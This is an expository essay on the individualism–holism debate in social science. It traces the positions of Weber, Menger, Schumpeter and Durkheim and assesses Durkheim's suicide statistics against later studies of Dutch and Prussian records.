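# Methodological individualism and the individualism–holism debate in social science

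## What individualists and holists disagree about

Methodological individualism is the rule that social scientists should explain social phenomena, such as recessions, revolutions and churches, through individual people and their actions. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the rule its best-known early statement in *Economy and Society* (1922). Its opponents, called holists, think that some good explanations have to cite institutions, structures or rates, and that an account of the people involved cannot always replace such explanations.

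Much of the debate concerns ordinary cases, such as a rise in crime that follows a rise in unemployment. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992), by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, made this example standard. A social-level explanation is that crime rose because unemployment rose. An individual-level explanation is that several thousand people lost their jobs, had little money and no prospect of work, and grew frustrated, and some of them began to steal. Jackson and Pettit argue that the two explanations carry different information, so neither is just a longer or shorter version of the other.

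Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. Here the explanandum, a higher crime rate, is the same in both explanations, and only the explanans differs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, most participants sort explanations by the explanans alone. If a bank runs out of cash because many depositors withdrew their money at once, the explanation counts as individualist, even though the bank's reserves are not a fact about one person. Some writers use a stricter convention that requires both the explanandum and the explanans to be about individuals. By that standard, the explanation about Anna and Ben would not be individualist, because it explains a crime rate.

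### Three questions about one crime wave

Ontological individualism is a thesis about what exists. It holds that social facts are wholly made up of, or fixed by, facts about individuals. This is hard to deny for an unemployment rate, which is the share of people wanting work who have none.

Many philosophers explain the "fixing" as supervenience. Informally, social facts supervene on facts about individuals if the social facts cannot differ unless something about the individuals also differs. There are several stricter, formal versions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a football club cannot turn into a golf club while its members keep exactly the same beliefs and relations to one another. Individuals can change, however, without the social facts changing. If Anna finds a job on the day Ben loses his, the unemployment rate stays the same. Supervenience is also different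 from causation. Jobless people make up the unemployment rate at any given moment, rather than causing it as a frost causes a poor harvest. Zahle and Collin (2014) point out in *Rethinking the Individualism-Holism Debate* that writers sometimes call this kind of analysis "explanation" too, which invites confusion because the dispute over explanation concerns what causes what over time.

Ontological holists hold that social phenomena exist over and above individuals. Zahle and Collin list five tests that writers have used for this: (1) whether social entities have causal powers that override those of people, (2) whether words like "school" can be translated into talk about people, (3) whether social entities have any ingredients besides people, (4) whether facts about people determine everything about social entities, and (5) whether some groups are agents with attitudes of their own. Few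 theorists now base their case on the first two tests. Most consider themselves individualists on the third or fourth, but a theorist can be an individualist on those and still be a holist on the fifth. Pettit and Christian List take this position when they argue that certain organized groups are agents.

Whether facts about individuals can explain the crime wave is a separate question. Explanatory individualism is the view that facts about individuals alone can always explain social phenomena. Explanatory holism is the view that some good social explanations must cite social facts. It does not imply that society exists apart from people. Someone can agree that an unemployment rate is nothing more than people without work and still think that the rate, rather than their biographies, explains the crime. In *methodological individualism today* (2012), a post on the blog Understanding Society,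 the philosopher Daniel Little finds only the individualist claims about what society is made of clearly plausible today. Little adds that these claims do not rule out satisfactory causal explanations of one set of social facts by another.

Methodological individualism proper is a claim about what social scientists, such as criminologists, ought to do. The sociologist Lars Udehn has observed that the explanatory thesis does not establish this claim, because the fact that one *can* explain social phenomena in terms of individuals does not yield a rule that one *should*. Joseph Heath, who reports the point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, describes a case that illustrates it. Violent crime fell steeply in the United States during the 1990s, and researchers tested rival hypotheses by comparing places. New York City and San Francisco policed their streets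 in very different ways and saw similar declines, which counts against policing strategy as the main cause. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing what any offender was thinking. A complete account of offenders' thoughts might also explain the decline, but a rule requiring every criminologist to find one could still be a poor use of their time.

A researcher can also follow the rule without accepting the thesis. The philosopher Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, rejects the idea that explanations citing people's reasons have some special explanatory quality, but allows that looking first at individuals and their situations may be a sensible working habit, since it is a reliable way to find the mechanisms at work. Most self-described methodological individualists have defended the explanatory thesis, and Ylikoski suggests that "explanatory individualism" would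 be a more accurate name for their doctrine.

### From composition to explanation

The most common mistake in this debate is to infer how a thing must be explained from what it is made of. J. W. N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper and the most persistent defender of individualism in the 1950s, made this inference openly. Watkins wrote in 1952 that people create all social phenomena; every price, for example, is one that somebody has charged. From this "truism" he inferred that social scientists can keep looking for explanations until they have reduced the phenomenon to psychology. Almost sixty years later, the sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere argued in the same way that social life exists only because of the actors who live it, and *consequently* any social fact must be explained by referring directly to what they do. Van Bouwel quotes both passages in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism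 Debate* and calls the inference an "ontological fallacy".

Sometimes an author makes no visible inference because they have not noticed that there are two claims. Hodgson (2007), in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, finds this in the economist Ludwig von Mises, who writes in his section on "the principle of methodological individualism" that the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal. That is a claim about who exists and acts, not about how to explain why a country has the death penalty.

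"Crime waves consist of what people do" implies "only what people do can explain crime waves" only if a good explanation of something must always be in terms of its components. Few would accept that premise in general. People consist of cells, but nobody concludes that cell biology must explain a strike. In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, the sociologist Lukes (1968) distinguished the claim about what society consists of from the claim about how to explain it. Lukes used "Truistic Social Atomism" for the view that society consists of people, and institutions of people plus rules and roles, and called methodological individualism "a prescription for explanation".

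Still, the charge of fallacy applies only to the strict inference. Watkins withdrew that inference in a second article within the year, and kept the weaker view that the truism *supports* individualism without entailing it. This view leaves open how much support the truism gives. Van Bouwel grants that ontological considerations can bear on the prospects of a particular theory or model, but objects to using them to settle the debate in advance, for all of social science, without looking at how social scientists actually explain things.

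### What counts as a social phenomenon

All of this assumes that one can tell a social fact from a fact about an individual. Holists usually list many social phenomena. These include organizations such as universities and firms, processes such as revolutions and economic growth, statistical properties such as literacy and suicide rates, cultures, and the density of social networks. They also include norms, such as the rule that cars drive on the right, and roles, such as nurse or bus driver.

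Individualists tend to remove the last two, norms and roles, from the list. Many of them say that a norm is just what individuals believe about how they should behave, and that a role is a property of the person who fills it, as being a bus driver is a property of Ben. Holists answer that nobody can be a bus driver unless there are bus services, so describing Ben this way already refers to an organization. Both sides are right that roles have the feature they point to, since a role belongs to an individual but also presupposes more than that individual. They disagree about which of these facts should decide how roles are classified.

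The same explanation can be individualist or holist, depending on which facts count as facts about individuals. The individual-level story about crime began with people losing their jobs. A job is a position with an employer, under a contract that courts will enforce, and "stealing" presupposes rules of property. If these count as facts about individuals, the story is individualist and individualism looks easy to satisfy. If they count as social facts, the story was partly holist from the start, and an individualist would have to retell it without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two camps often talk past each other for this reason. Julie Zahle's *Limits to Levels in the Methodological Individualism–Holism Debate* goes further and argues that explanations which pass as individualist typically span several levels, so the phrase "individual-level explanation"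 misdescribes them.

Disagreement over which properties count as individual also affects the debate about ontology. Ylikoski notes that until it is resolved, nobody can assess whether social properties supervene on individual ones.

### Five positions on explanation

With that uncertainty in the background, Van Bouwel sorts the views about explanation into five. The right-hand column applies them to the crime wave.

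| Position | Claim | The rise in crime |
|---|---|---|
| Strong individualism | Individuals, their properties and their actions can or must explain every social phenomenon | The account of the people must explain it |
| Weaker individualism | Individualist explanations are always better, even where a holist one is satisfactory; they may give institutions a part | Both accounts may do; the one about people is better |
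| Explanatory pluralism | Social science needs both kinds, and the question asked decides which is better | It depends on what one wants to know about the rise |
| Weaker holism | Holist explanations are always better, even where an individualist one is satisfactory | Both accounts may do; the one about unemployment is better |
| Strong holism | Structures, institutions, functions or culture can or must explain every social phenomenon | Unemployment, or some other social fact, must explain it |

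None of the five positions is about what society is made of. The phrase "can or must" in the two strong positions is Van Bouwel's, and it combines the explanatory thesis with the methodological rule. The two have to be separated whenever someone accepts one without the other.

Strong holism, at the bottom of the table, has few defenders today, if any. Most people called holists hold what Van Bouwel calls explanatory pluralism. The labels can mislead, because Zahle and Collin use "weak methodological holism" for the view that both kinds of explanation are indispensable, which is Van Bouwel's middle row and not the fourth. Explanatory holism, as defined above, also requires only the position in the middle row. Many weaker individualists now include institutions in their explanations, which makes it hard to say what separates them from moderate holists.

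Watkins and the political theorist Jon Elster thought individualism close to trivial, while Lukes and Hodgson think it highly implausible. Ylikoski thinks the argument has been so heated because the two sides have different targets. The defenders want to keep certain things out of social science, such as laws of history that override human choices, or purposes belonging to a nation or a class. Hardly any of their critics believe in such things. The critics attack the wording of the doctrine, which, if taken strictly, would also rule out sensible explanations like the one from unemployment.

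### Method and politics

Political individualism is a view about how people should live together, for instance that the state should leave them free to pursue their own ends. It has little in common with methodological individualism besides the name. The economist Joseph Schumpeter introduced the term "methodological individualism" in 1908 partly to distinguish the two. In *On the Concept of Social Value*, Schumpeter (1909) told English-speaking readers that the question was purely methodological and had "nothing whatever to do with the great problems of individualism and collectivism". Weber called it "a tremendous misunderstanding" to think that an individualistic method involves an individualistic system of values.

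Friedrich Hayek and Popper, writing under the threat of totalitarianism, thought that liberalism rested on methodological individualism and that the ideologies opposed to it rested on holism. Lukes rejected this link by distinguishing three claims. The first, that people set up and maintain institutions to serve ends they already had, is a claim about explanation and a version of methodological individualism. The other two are that institutions do serve individuals' ends and that they ought to. Neither follows from methodological individualism or implies it.

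The best evidence that people with similar political values can disagree about method comes from Marxists in the 1980s. Elster and other analytical Marxists, who wanted to restate Marx's theory with the tools of analytic philosophy and economics, adopted methodological individualism. Other Marxists, such as Ernest Mandel, rejected Elster's approach completely.

Udehn counts three periods of intense debate. In the first, around 1900, Weber and the French sociologist Émile Durkheim took opposite sides, and Weber was largely concerned with how to define collective concepts such as "the state". In the second, in the 1950s, Hayek, Popper and Watkins defended individualism against Maurice Mandelbaum, Ernest Gellner and Leon Goldstein, and the debate shifted to explanation and whether there are laws of society. The third began around 1980 with Elster, the sociologist James Coleman, Pettit and others,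 who argued less about laws than about mechanisms, the step-by-step processes that link one social fact to another. Udehn thought this period was still under way in 2002, as did Zahle and Collin in 2014.

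## Explanation through individual action in Menger, Schumpeter and Weber

The first period of debate grew out of a quarrel among economists. In 1883 Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, published a book on method that attacked the way German economists worked. Gustav Schmoller, who led the German historical school, criticized it sharply the same year, and Menger replied in 1884 with sixteen letters on *The Errors of Historicism*. Historians call the dispute the Methodenstreit, or "battle of methods".

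Economists of the historical school thought that understanding an economy required knowing its place in the history of a particular people. They collected facts about customs, institutions and periods, and expected any laws they found to hold only for a time. Schmoller described the national economy as a real whole that acts on its own parts, under the influence of the people's spirit. The sociologist Nathalie Bulle quotes this description in *Methodological Individualism: Introduction and Founding Texts* (2024), along with passages in which Schmoller treats races as communities of blood and spirit. The quotations come from a treatise of 1900, and Bulle is a committed defender of individualism, so they are a poor guide to what Schmoller argued in 1883.

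Menger thought economics needed two kinds of theoretical research, and he did not want to abolish historical research. "Empirical-realistic" research looks for regularities in events as they actually occur. "Exact" research isolates the simplest elements of a phenomenon and works out how the phenomenon arises from them. In economics those elements are individuals and what they are trying to get, and the result explains only the economic side of events. Schmoller left Menger's question about elements unanswered because he treated the dispute as one between induction and deduction, which he thought his own method had already reconciled.

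The main objection to Menger's programme was that a society, like an organism, is an indivisible whole, so taking it apart destroys what one wanted to understand. Menger answered that physiologists trace the physical and chemical processes inside animals without denying that an animal is a unit, and that this unity is one of the things they want to explain. He was also impatient with writers who called the growth of an institution "organic" without explaining it further, which is no more an explanation than a naturalist attributing the origin of animals to their "natural growth".

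### How money could arise without a plan

People create some institutions deliberately, by agreement or by law, but others, such as language, markets and much of morality, seem to have developed without a plan. Menger thought that perhaps the most curious problem in social science was how institutions that serve the common good can arise when nobody set out to create them.

Menger's main example was money. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), he pointed out that it is much harder to see why everybody in a nation should accept little metal disks that appear to have no use than why someone would swap a good for a more useful one. Plato and Aristotle had held that money rests on agreement or law. Menger accepted this for some cases, such as new colonies whose settlers already knew about money, but he thought lawmakers had more often only recognized a good that was already circulating.

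Menger's own explanation starts from barter. A potter who wants grain can rarely find somebody who has grain to spare and also wants pots. But some goods are easier to trade away than others. Among nomads, for example, many people will take cattle. A potter who cannot find a grain seller in need of pots can therefore accept cattle for them, even with enough cattle at home, because someone with grain is more likely to want a cow than a pot. Menger called this ease of disposal saleableness, and defined it as the ease with which people can dispose of a good at a market, at any convenient time and at current prices (quoted in Dalziel, *Money*).

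Accepting the cattle brings the potter closer to getting the grain even if nobody yet regards cattle as money, so the first traders to accept such a good don't need to agree on it with anyone else. Only a few people see the advantage at first. Others notice that these traders are doing well and copy them, and each new person who accepts the good makes it easier to pass on. Eventually it becomes customary to accept a few goods that are easy to sell, carry, store and divide. Precious metals have these qualities to an unusual degree.

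Menger's *Investigations* (1883) applied the same reasoning to new settlements. The first farmers, the first innkeeper and the first teacher each arrive for their own reasons, and together they produce a village that none of them planned. Market prices, wages and interest rates also come about this way, so for Menger, explaining the origin of an institution and explaining a price were the same kind of task.

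Menger's account of money shows that a medium of exchange *could* arise without a plan, but it is weaker as history. He lists early currencies that fit the account, including cattle, hides, cowrie shells, cocoa beans and tea bricks, but he does not follow any one society through the stages. The account also begins with people who already own things, meet at markets and learn from their neighbours, so the individuals whose choices explain money already live in a society.

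### Schumpeter's narrower doctrine

Schumpeter was twenty-five when he used the term "methodological individualism" as a chapter title in his first book. Bulle (2025), in *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, finds an earlier use by the French historian Élie Halévy in 1904.

The term "methodological individualism" came out of Austrian economics, fourteen years before Weber's *Economy and Society* appeared. Schumpeter studied at the University of Vienna from 1901 to 1906 and belonged to the seminar of Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, a leading Austrian economist. Heath, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls Schumpeter a student of Weber and says that he used the term for Weber's view, but according to Bulle's 2024 book, the earliest evidence that the two knew each other dates from the early 1910s. Schumpeter may well have read Weber's early essays, but Hayek, in his preface to the English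 translation of Schumpeter's 1908 chapter, calls it "entirely Mengerian".

Schumpeter also claimed much less than Menger or Weber. He was defending what he called pure theory, the formal core of economics, which explains prices by starting from the goods that individuals own. Critics complained that individuals do not live in isolation and that society shapes what they want. Schumpeter agreed, and was even willing to say that social influences determine what individuals do and that each individual is an infinitesimal factor in the result. He thought this did not matter for his purpose, because he was only asking which simplification leads most conveniently to a theory of prices. An ethnologist, he remarked, does not care about the colour of any one person's hair, but has to look at individual heads to learn which colour is typical of a population.

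On this view, economists do not need concepts such as "national wealth" to explain prices. In an English article of 1909, Schumpeter used the same argument against "social value", the idea that society as a whole, and not just its members, places a value on goods. *A Century of Methodological Individualism* (Denis 2009) identifies this article as the first use of the term "methodological individualism" in English. *The Social Value Debate* recounts that Schumpeter traced the popularity of "social value" mainly to the American economist John Bates Clark. Schumpeter again confined the question to "the purposes of pure theory only".

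Schumpeter expected little from the method outside pure theory. He wrote that individualism would not get anyone very far in sociology, and he did not think this a great loss. His "methodological individualism" was therefore a modelling convention for one part of economics, not a form of explanatory individualism or a rule for social scientists in general, and a holist about everything else could adopt it. Schumpeter asked only that the method deliver useful results. Bulle complains that this misses the point of Menger's method, which was supposed to uncover the factors that really work together to produce a price or an institution.

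### Weber's argument from understanding

Weber wanted to use the method in sociology, where Schumpeter thought it had little to offer. In March 1920 Weber wrote to the economist Robert Liefmann that he had become a sociologist largely to put an end to the habit of working with collective concepts. He told Liefmann that sociology, too, had to start from the actions of individuals. He set out his reasons in the opening chapter of *Economy and Society*.

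Weber begins his argument by defining sociology as a science that seeks to understand social action by interpreting it, and in that way to explain its course and effects. To understand an action is to grasp what it means to the person who performs it. Anyone can see that a man is chopping wood, but understanding why he does it means learning, for example, that he is earning a wage, stocking his own woodpile or working off his temper.

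This sort of understanding applies only to behaviour that means something to the person, which Weber calls "action". Action is *social* when the person takes account of how others behave. A collision between two cyclists is a mere event, like a natural occurrence, but their attempts to avoid each other are social action, and so are the insults or calm discussion afterwards. When it starts to rain and everybody in the street opens an umbrella, they are acting, but not socially, because each is responding to the rain. Floods, ageing and death can matter a great deal to sociologists, but only as conditions that people have to deal with.

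Weber then adds that only individuals act in this sense. A state or a company has no motives beyond those of the people in it, so a sociologist who wants to understand a collective has to treat it as the result of individuals' acts and as a way of organizing those acts. Lawyers may still treat a company as a person, since they have different purposes. For the sociologist, a state exists only as long as there is some chance that people will keep acting in the relevant ways.

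Weber denies that the state is an agent, but he gives people's beliefs about it a powerful, often dominant, causal role. Judges, officials and ordinary citizens act on the belief that the state exists and that its orders are valid.

Individuals have a special place in Weber's sociology because they are the only things in it with motives that one can understand, not because he generally prefers to explain large things by small ones. His comparison with cells shows this. Cells are smaller than people, and he agrees that for some purposes scientists may treat a person as an association of cells. Scientists can discover rules that cells follow, but they cannot understand a cell's reasons, because a cell, like an unemployment rate, has none. Heath accordingly calls the "individualism" in the doctrine a by-product of Weber's interest in action.

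Weber did allow sociologists to begin with the social whole, because they need to know what a king, an official or an entrepreneur does that matters to the group before they ask about motives. Research on termites may have to stop at the part that workers and soldiers play in keeping the colony alive, but sociologists can go on to ask what leads the officials and members of a community to behave in ways that keep it going. Weber thought the real work of sociology began with this question, which applied to a socialist economy as much as to any other.

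Much of Weber's argument depends on his opening definition of sociology. He knew this, and wrote that his kind of sociology "cannot and should not be imposed on anyone". A criminologist who compares crime rates in New York and San Francisco is not doing sociology in Weber's sense, but his argument doesn't show that the comparison is a mistake. The claim in his letter to Liefmann is more sweeping than the reasons in the book support. Weber also asserts that only individuals act more than he argues for it, and anyone who believes, with List and Pettit, that some organized groups are agents will reject this claim.

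### Ideal types and rational action

Weber treated even a plausible interpretation of an action as a hypothesis, which the sociologist has to compare with what people actually did. People hide their motives, sometimes from themselves, and often have conflicting ones. Weber's example is Gresham's law, according to which people hold back coins that are officially undervalued and spend the others. The reasoning is easy to follow, but Weber says it would be worthless without evidence that people behave this way. That evidence exists, since undervalued coins do disappear from circulation.

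Sociologists also want to generalize, which they cannot do from the private motives of particular people. Weber's solution was the ideal type, a deliberately pure model of a kind of action or institution that real cases only approximate. "Ideal" here does not mean desirable. To explain a stock market panic, one works out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm and rational, then attributes the difference to fear. Historians of the 1866 war between Prussia and Austria similarly ask how the opposing commanders, Moltke and Benedek, would have acted with perfect rationality and full knowledge of both armies. Where the real decisions differ, they look for misinformation, a mistake in reasoning or a trait of temperament.

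Rational action makes a good baseline because it is the easiest kind to understand without ambiguity. Weber did not think it was the most common. Most of the time, in his view, people act from habit or impulse and are only dimly aware of what they mean by it. He distinguished four pure types of action:

- **Instrumentally rational** action weighs means, ends and side effects.
- **Value-rational** action follows a conviction, such as a religious duty, whatever the consequences.
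- **Affective** action comes from a present emotion.
- **Traditional** action comes from settled habit.

Heath concludes that the sociologist's model *must* be a model of rational action, but Weber's wording is weaker. In the sentence Heath quotes, Weber calls it "convenient" to treat irrational behaviour as a deviation from a rational type. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says that ideal types can themselves be irrational, and gives a consistently mystical attitude to life as one example. His individualism therefore does not require everyone in the model to calculate rationally.

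### Was the original doctrine atomist?

Atomism, in Pettit's later sense, is the view that individuals have their mental capacities independently of their social relations. Thomas Hobbes is the usual example. In *De Cive*, he asks the reader to imagine men who have just sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no obligations to one another. An atomist first describes people like these, then deduces what will happen when they meet.

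Weber asks that explanations go through people's motives, but he leaves open how people came to have them. His argument therefore does not require individuals formed outside society. In his examples, a trader accepts money because he expects many unknown others to accept it later, and a judge acts on an idea of the state. Nobody could have either motive outside a society.

Heath uses this contrast to name Weber as the founder of methodological individualism and to place Menger among the atomists. Udehn, whom Van Bouwel quotes, instead finds the first ambitious programme of methodological individualism in Menger's 1883 book. As evidence of atomism, Heath cites Menger's wish to reduce complicated phenomena to their elements. Menger did call his approach "atomistic" more than once, but he meant that it explained a whole through its parts, and in a note he warned against interpreting society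 in the atomistic manner of the natural sciences. He comes closest to Hobbes when he imagines the first states, in which heads of families with no political ties submit to stronger neighbours for protection, but even these people have families and neighbours. Menger's talk of elements is not enough to show that he was an atomist.

Bulle's 2025 article goes further and argues that there was a single original doctrine, and that it was not reductionist. Bulle names its founders as Menger, Weber and Georg Simmel, a German sociologist. Weber recommended Simmel's work on understanding to his readers. According to Bulle, the founders agreed that individuals, acting on their reasons, are the causes of what happens in social life. Those reasons depend on meanings that people learn from one another, as they learn a language. If so, no psychology of isolated individuals could replace social science.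 Hayek, whom Bulle counts as an heir to this doctrine, later took up the demand that explanation start from the ideas that guide people's actions. Bulle thinks the reductionist version was largely the work of critics from the 1950s onwards. Many of them read the founders through logical empiricism, a movement that aimed to unify the sciences by reducing each one to a more basic one.

This fits Weber well, and also Simmel, who held that churches and legal systems outlast their members because people hand on shared ways of interpreting the world. It fits Menger less well. His account of money depends on self-interest and imitation and has little to do with shared meanings, and he sought "exact" laws of a kind that Weber did not accept. Schumpeter, who established the name, is not on Bulle's list of founders, and his version leaves out meaning altogether. The original doctrine therefore seems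 unified partly because of whom Bulle counts as a founder.

Whether the doctrine was reductionist also depends on what one means by reduction. Weber held that when sociologists talk about a state or a nation, they refer only to what individuals do or might do, and critics who call him a reductionist in this sense read him correctly. Critics are wrong, however, if they mean that he thought people's motives could be explained without reference to their society.

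## Durkheim's case that social facts have social causes

Weber accepted that people take many of their motives from their society, but he still explained social life through those motives. Émile Durkheim had already argued that if society gives people their motives, anyone who explains society by those motives mistakes an effect for a cause. He set out this view in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895; English translation 1982) and applied it to suicide two years later.

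### What makes a fact social

Everybody eats, sleeps and reasons, but Durkheim did not count these as social facts, because sociology would then have had no subject of its own. In his opening chapter, *What is a Social Fact?*, he named two defining features of social facts. The first is that they exist outside the individual. The practices of a religion exist before its believers are born, and a language or a currency works the same way whether or not a particular person uses it.

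The second mark of a social fact is constraint. Courts punish people who break the law, and neighbours laugh at people who dress oddly. Nobody forces a Frenchman to speak French with his compatriots, but he cannot get by otherwise. An industrialist may use the previous century's methods, but he will go bankrupt. People who conform willingly hardly notice the pressure, just as they do not notice the weight of the air. Durkheim thought constraint was easiest to see in the upbringing of children, whom adults press to be clean, calm and obedient until habit makes the pressure unnecessary.

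Durkheim also gave a second definition, which he considered equivalent, under which a social fact is a way of acting that is general throughout a society but exists independently of the individual cases. He meant that a custom is widespread because the group imposes it, and that being widespread is not enough to make it a social fact. He also counted suicide rates as social facts, arguing that the private circumstances of each death cancel out in a rate and that what remains expresses "a certain state of the collective mind".

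"Constraint" covers different things in these examples. A judge means to punish the thief, while nobody sets out to ruin the old-fashioned industrialist, whose customers buy cheaper goods elsewhere. In both cases, individuals do the constraining. Daniel Little makes this point in *Durkheim's social holism* with the example of a guest who spits into a napkin at a formal dinner. The other guests are disgusted and stop inviting the offender. The rule is external to that guest but not to everybody at the table. Durkheim's two marks therefore leave open whether individuals can explain social facts.

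### The argument from combination

Durkheim held that sociologists must look for the determining cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, not among the states of individual minds. He added that whenever somebody explains a social phenomenon directly by a psychological one, we can be sure the explanation is false.

Durkheim agreed that a society contains nothing but individuals, but he argued that combining things can produce properties that none of the ingredients has. A living cell contains nothing but chemical particles, none of which is alive. Bronze is hard although the copper, tin and lead in it are soft, and water is liquid although it consists of two gases. Durkheim thought that people who associate with one another also produce something new. For example, harmless individuals may commit atrocities in a crowd and be horrified afterwards. He concluded that someone who studies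 the members of a group separately will understand nothing about the group.

This is a good argument against studying people separately, but it does not show that individuals cannot explain what a group does. Metallurgists explain the hardness of bronze by how tin atoms sit among copper atoms. *The Concepts of Holism and Reductionism in Sociological Theory* (Allwood 1973) reports a similar reply about society, that the "new" properties disappear once one counts the relations between individuals as well as the individuals. Allwood's example of a new property is Adam Smith's pin factory, where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day although none of them could have made twenty alone. An account of who did which step, and who handed the work to whom, explains the difference. Later theories of emergence try to say when a whole has properties that no such account could explain, but Durkheim's examples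 are not enough to show that societies have them.

Durkheim had a better argument from variation. Human nature is much the same everywhere, so it cannot explain why families, religions and legal systems differ so much. Writers who explained marriage by sexual jealousy, or the family by fatherly affection, overlooked that these feelings also vary from one society to another. He also pointed out that people are born into a society, which grew out of an earlier one, rather than choosing to associate. On this view, human nature makes social life possible but does not give it any particular form. Durkheim therefore recommended psychology to sociologists as a preparation and a source of suggestions, but looked for causes in features of a society such as its size and how closely its members share a common life.

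Durkheim's argument from variation counts against explaining institutions by general human nature, but not against Weber, who explained them by what particular people believed and wanted in their circumstances.

### Suicide as the test

Few acts seem more private than suicide, so a social explanation of it would strongly support Durkheim's rule. In *Suicide* (1897), he asked why some populations have higher suicide rates than others, rather than why any particular person had died.

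Durkheim began with the stability of suicide rates. Jones (1986) explains in *Suicide (1897)*, a summary of Durkheim's book, that a country's suicide rate varied less from year to year than its general death rate, and differed more from one country to another. Durkheim inferred that each society has its own definite tendency to suicide. But stability alone is weak evidence for this. If each person in a country of 10 million independently has a 13 in 100,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given year, about 1,300 will do so, and chance will typically move the total by only about 36, or less than 3 percent. The rate would therefore be stable without any collective force. The persistent differences in this chance between countries are what need explaining.

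Durkheim then ruled out explanations that were not social, including insanity, heredity, climate and imitation. He rejected drinking as a cause because it was not heaviest in the regions with the most suicides, and heat because suicides were already declining in July and August. Jones calls this "argument by elimination". It works only if the list of rival explanations is complete and each rejection is sound.

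Durkheim's best-known evidence concerns religion. He compared suicide rates within countries as well as between them, because countries such as Spain and Prussia differ in many ways besides religion. The table gives his figures for suicides per million inhabitants.

| Places compared | Catholic | Mixed | Protestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| European states | 58 | 96 | 190 |
| Bavarian provinces, 1867–75 | 75 (over 90% Catholic) | 135 (50–90% Catholic) | 192 (under 50% Catholic) |
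| Swiss cantons | 87 | 212 | 326 |

In Switzerland the gap appeared among both French and German speakers, which suggested that nationality was not responsible.

The Catholic and Protestant churches condemned suicide equally strongly, so Durkheim looked for a more general difference between them. Protestants read the Bible for themselves, while Catholics accepted a faith that their clergy had already interpreted. He thought Protestants had this freedom because they shared fewer beliefs and practices to begin with, which made their church less integrated. He held that the strong common life of an integrated group protects its members from suicide. He explained the low rates among Jews similarly, arguing that hostility from outside had forced them into close communities. England was Protestant but had only about 80 suicides per million, against 140 to 400 in Protestant Germany. He noted that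 the Anglican church had a hierarchy and more clergy for its size than other Protestant churches. Large families also seemed to protect their members, and suicides fell during great popular wars.

The single idea of integration covers religion, family and war, which is impressive. But Durkheim had only indirect signs of integration, such as the number of clergy, and this let him fit awkward cases to the theory. He expected suicide to rise with education, because he traced both to the decline of traditional belief. Jews were well educated but had few suicides. He argued that they studied for a different reason, to protect themselves against hostility, and concluded that the exception confirmed his law.

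### From districts to people

A high suicide rate in Protestant districts does not by itself show that Protestants are more likely to kill themselves, because the deaths might be those of Catholics who live there. Inferring what individuals do from the averages of their groups is called the ecological fallacy, and the usual reference is William Robinson's 1950 article.

| District | Suicides among Protestants | Suicides among Catholics | All suicides |
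|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Protestant | 9 of 90,000 | 11 of 10,000 | 20 |
| Mostly Catholic | 1 of 10,000 | 9 of 90,000 | 10 |
| Both together | 10 of 100,000 | 20 of 100,000 | 30 |

The Protestant district has twice as many suicides as the Catholic one, yet Catholics are twice as likely as Protestants to die by suicide.

Critics often say that Durkheim committed this fallacy, and his comparisons of provinces and cantons are vulnerable to it. But *Suicide* also lists suicide rates by people's own religion, and Protestants had the higher rate in every place and period listed. In Prussia in 1869–72, for example, there were 187 suicides per million Protestants and 69 per million Catholics. The fallacy would also do less damage to a claim only about groups. If the small Catholic minority in the invented example has a high suicide rate because its district is badly integrated, Durkheim would be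 right about the district but wrong about Protestants.

### Did Catholics hide their suicides?

A more serious worry is whether the recorded rates were accurate. A Catholic family had good reason to conceal a suicide, since the priest might refuse burial in consecrated ground, and a sympathetic Catholic doctor might record a doubtful case as something other than suicide.

Van Poppel and Day (1996), in *A Test of Durkheim's Theory of Suicide*, examined this with Dutch records from 1905 to 1910, the only years in which officials coded the religion of each person who died. These individual records avoid the ecological fallacy, and a doctor had to certify the cause of death. After adjusting for age, van Poppel and Day found that the recorded suicide rate of Catholics was 47 percent of the Protestant rate among men and 35 percent among women. But deaths in the vaguest categories were more common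 among Catholics. Among men, the Catholic rate was 43 percent higher for "sudden death" and 93 percent higher for ill-defined or unspecified causes, and the figures for women were similar. Van Poppel and Day concluded that the gap in suicide rates between Catholics and Protestants came entirely from the way officials and doctors recorded deaths.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. If doctors had only moved Catholic suicides into other categories, the total for suicides, accidents, sudden deaths and unclear causes together would have been about the same for both religions. But it was 44 percent higher among Catholic men and 62 percent higher among Catholic women. Something besides hidden suicides must have raised the Catholic figures, perhaps poorer diagnosis or the higher overall Catholic death rate, and it could account for all of the excess. The study shows that many Catholic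 suicides could have been recorded as other deaths, but not how many were.

In *Social Cohesion, Religious Beliefs, and the Effect of Protestantism on Suicide*, the economists Becker and Woessmann (2015) studied Prussia, the source of some of Durkheim's figures. They compared 452 counties in 1869–71, shortly after local authorities, rather than the churches, began counting suicides. The suicide rate averaged 13 per 100,000 inhabitants a year, and it was about 14.5 per 100,000 higher in wholly Protestant counties than in wholly Catholic ones.

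This difference might have existed before anybody was Protestant, if the regions that converted were already unlike the others. To deal with this, Becker and Woessmann used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther began the Reformation in 1517. Protestantism tended to spread outwards from there, and the Protestant share of a county was 7 to 9 percentage points lower for every 100 kilometres of distance. They then used only the part of the variation in religion that distance predicts. By this method, going from a wholly Catholic to a wholly Protestant county adds about 15 to 20 suicides per 100,000 people. In the version published in a journal in 2018, they also confirm the effect with models based on changes over time.

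The method assumes that distance from Wittenberg affects suicide only through religion. Becker and Woessmann support this with evidence that, before 1517, places near Wittenberg did not differ systematically from distant ones in city size, trade, schools or monasteries. Nobody can check suicide rates from before 1517, so the size of the effect remains somewhat uncertain.

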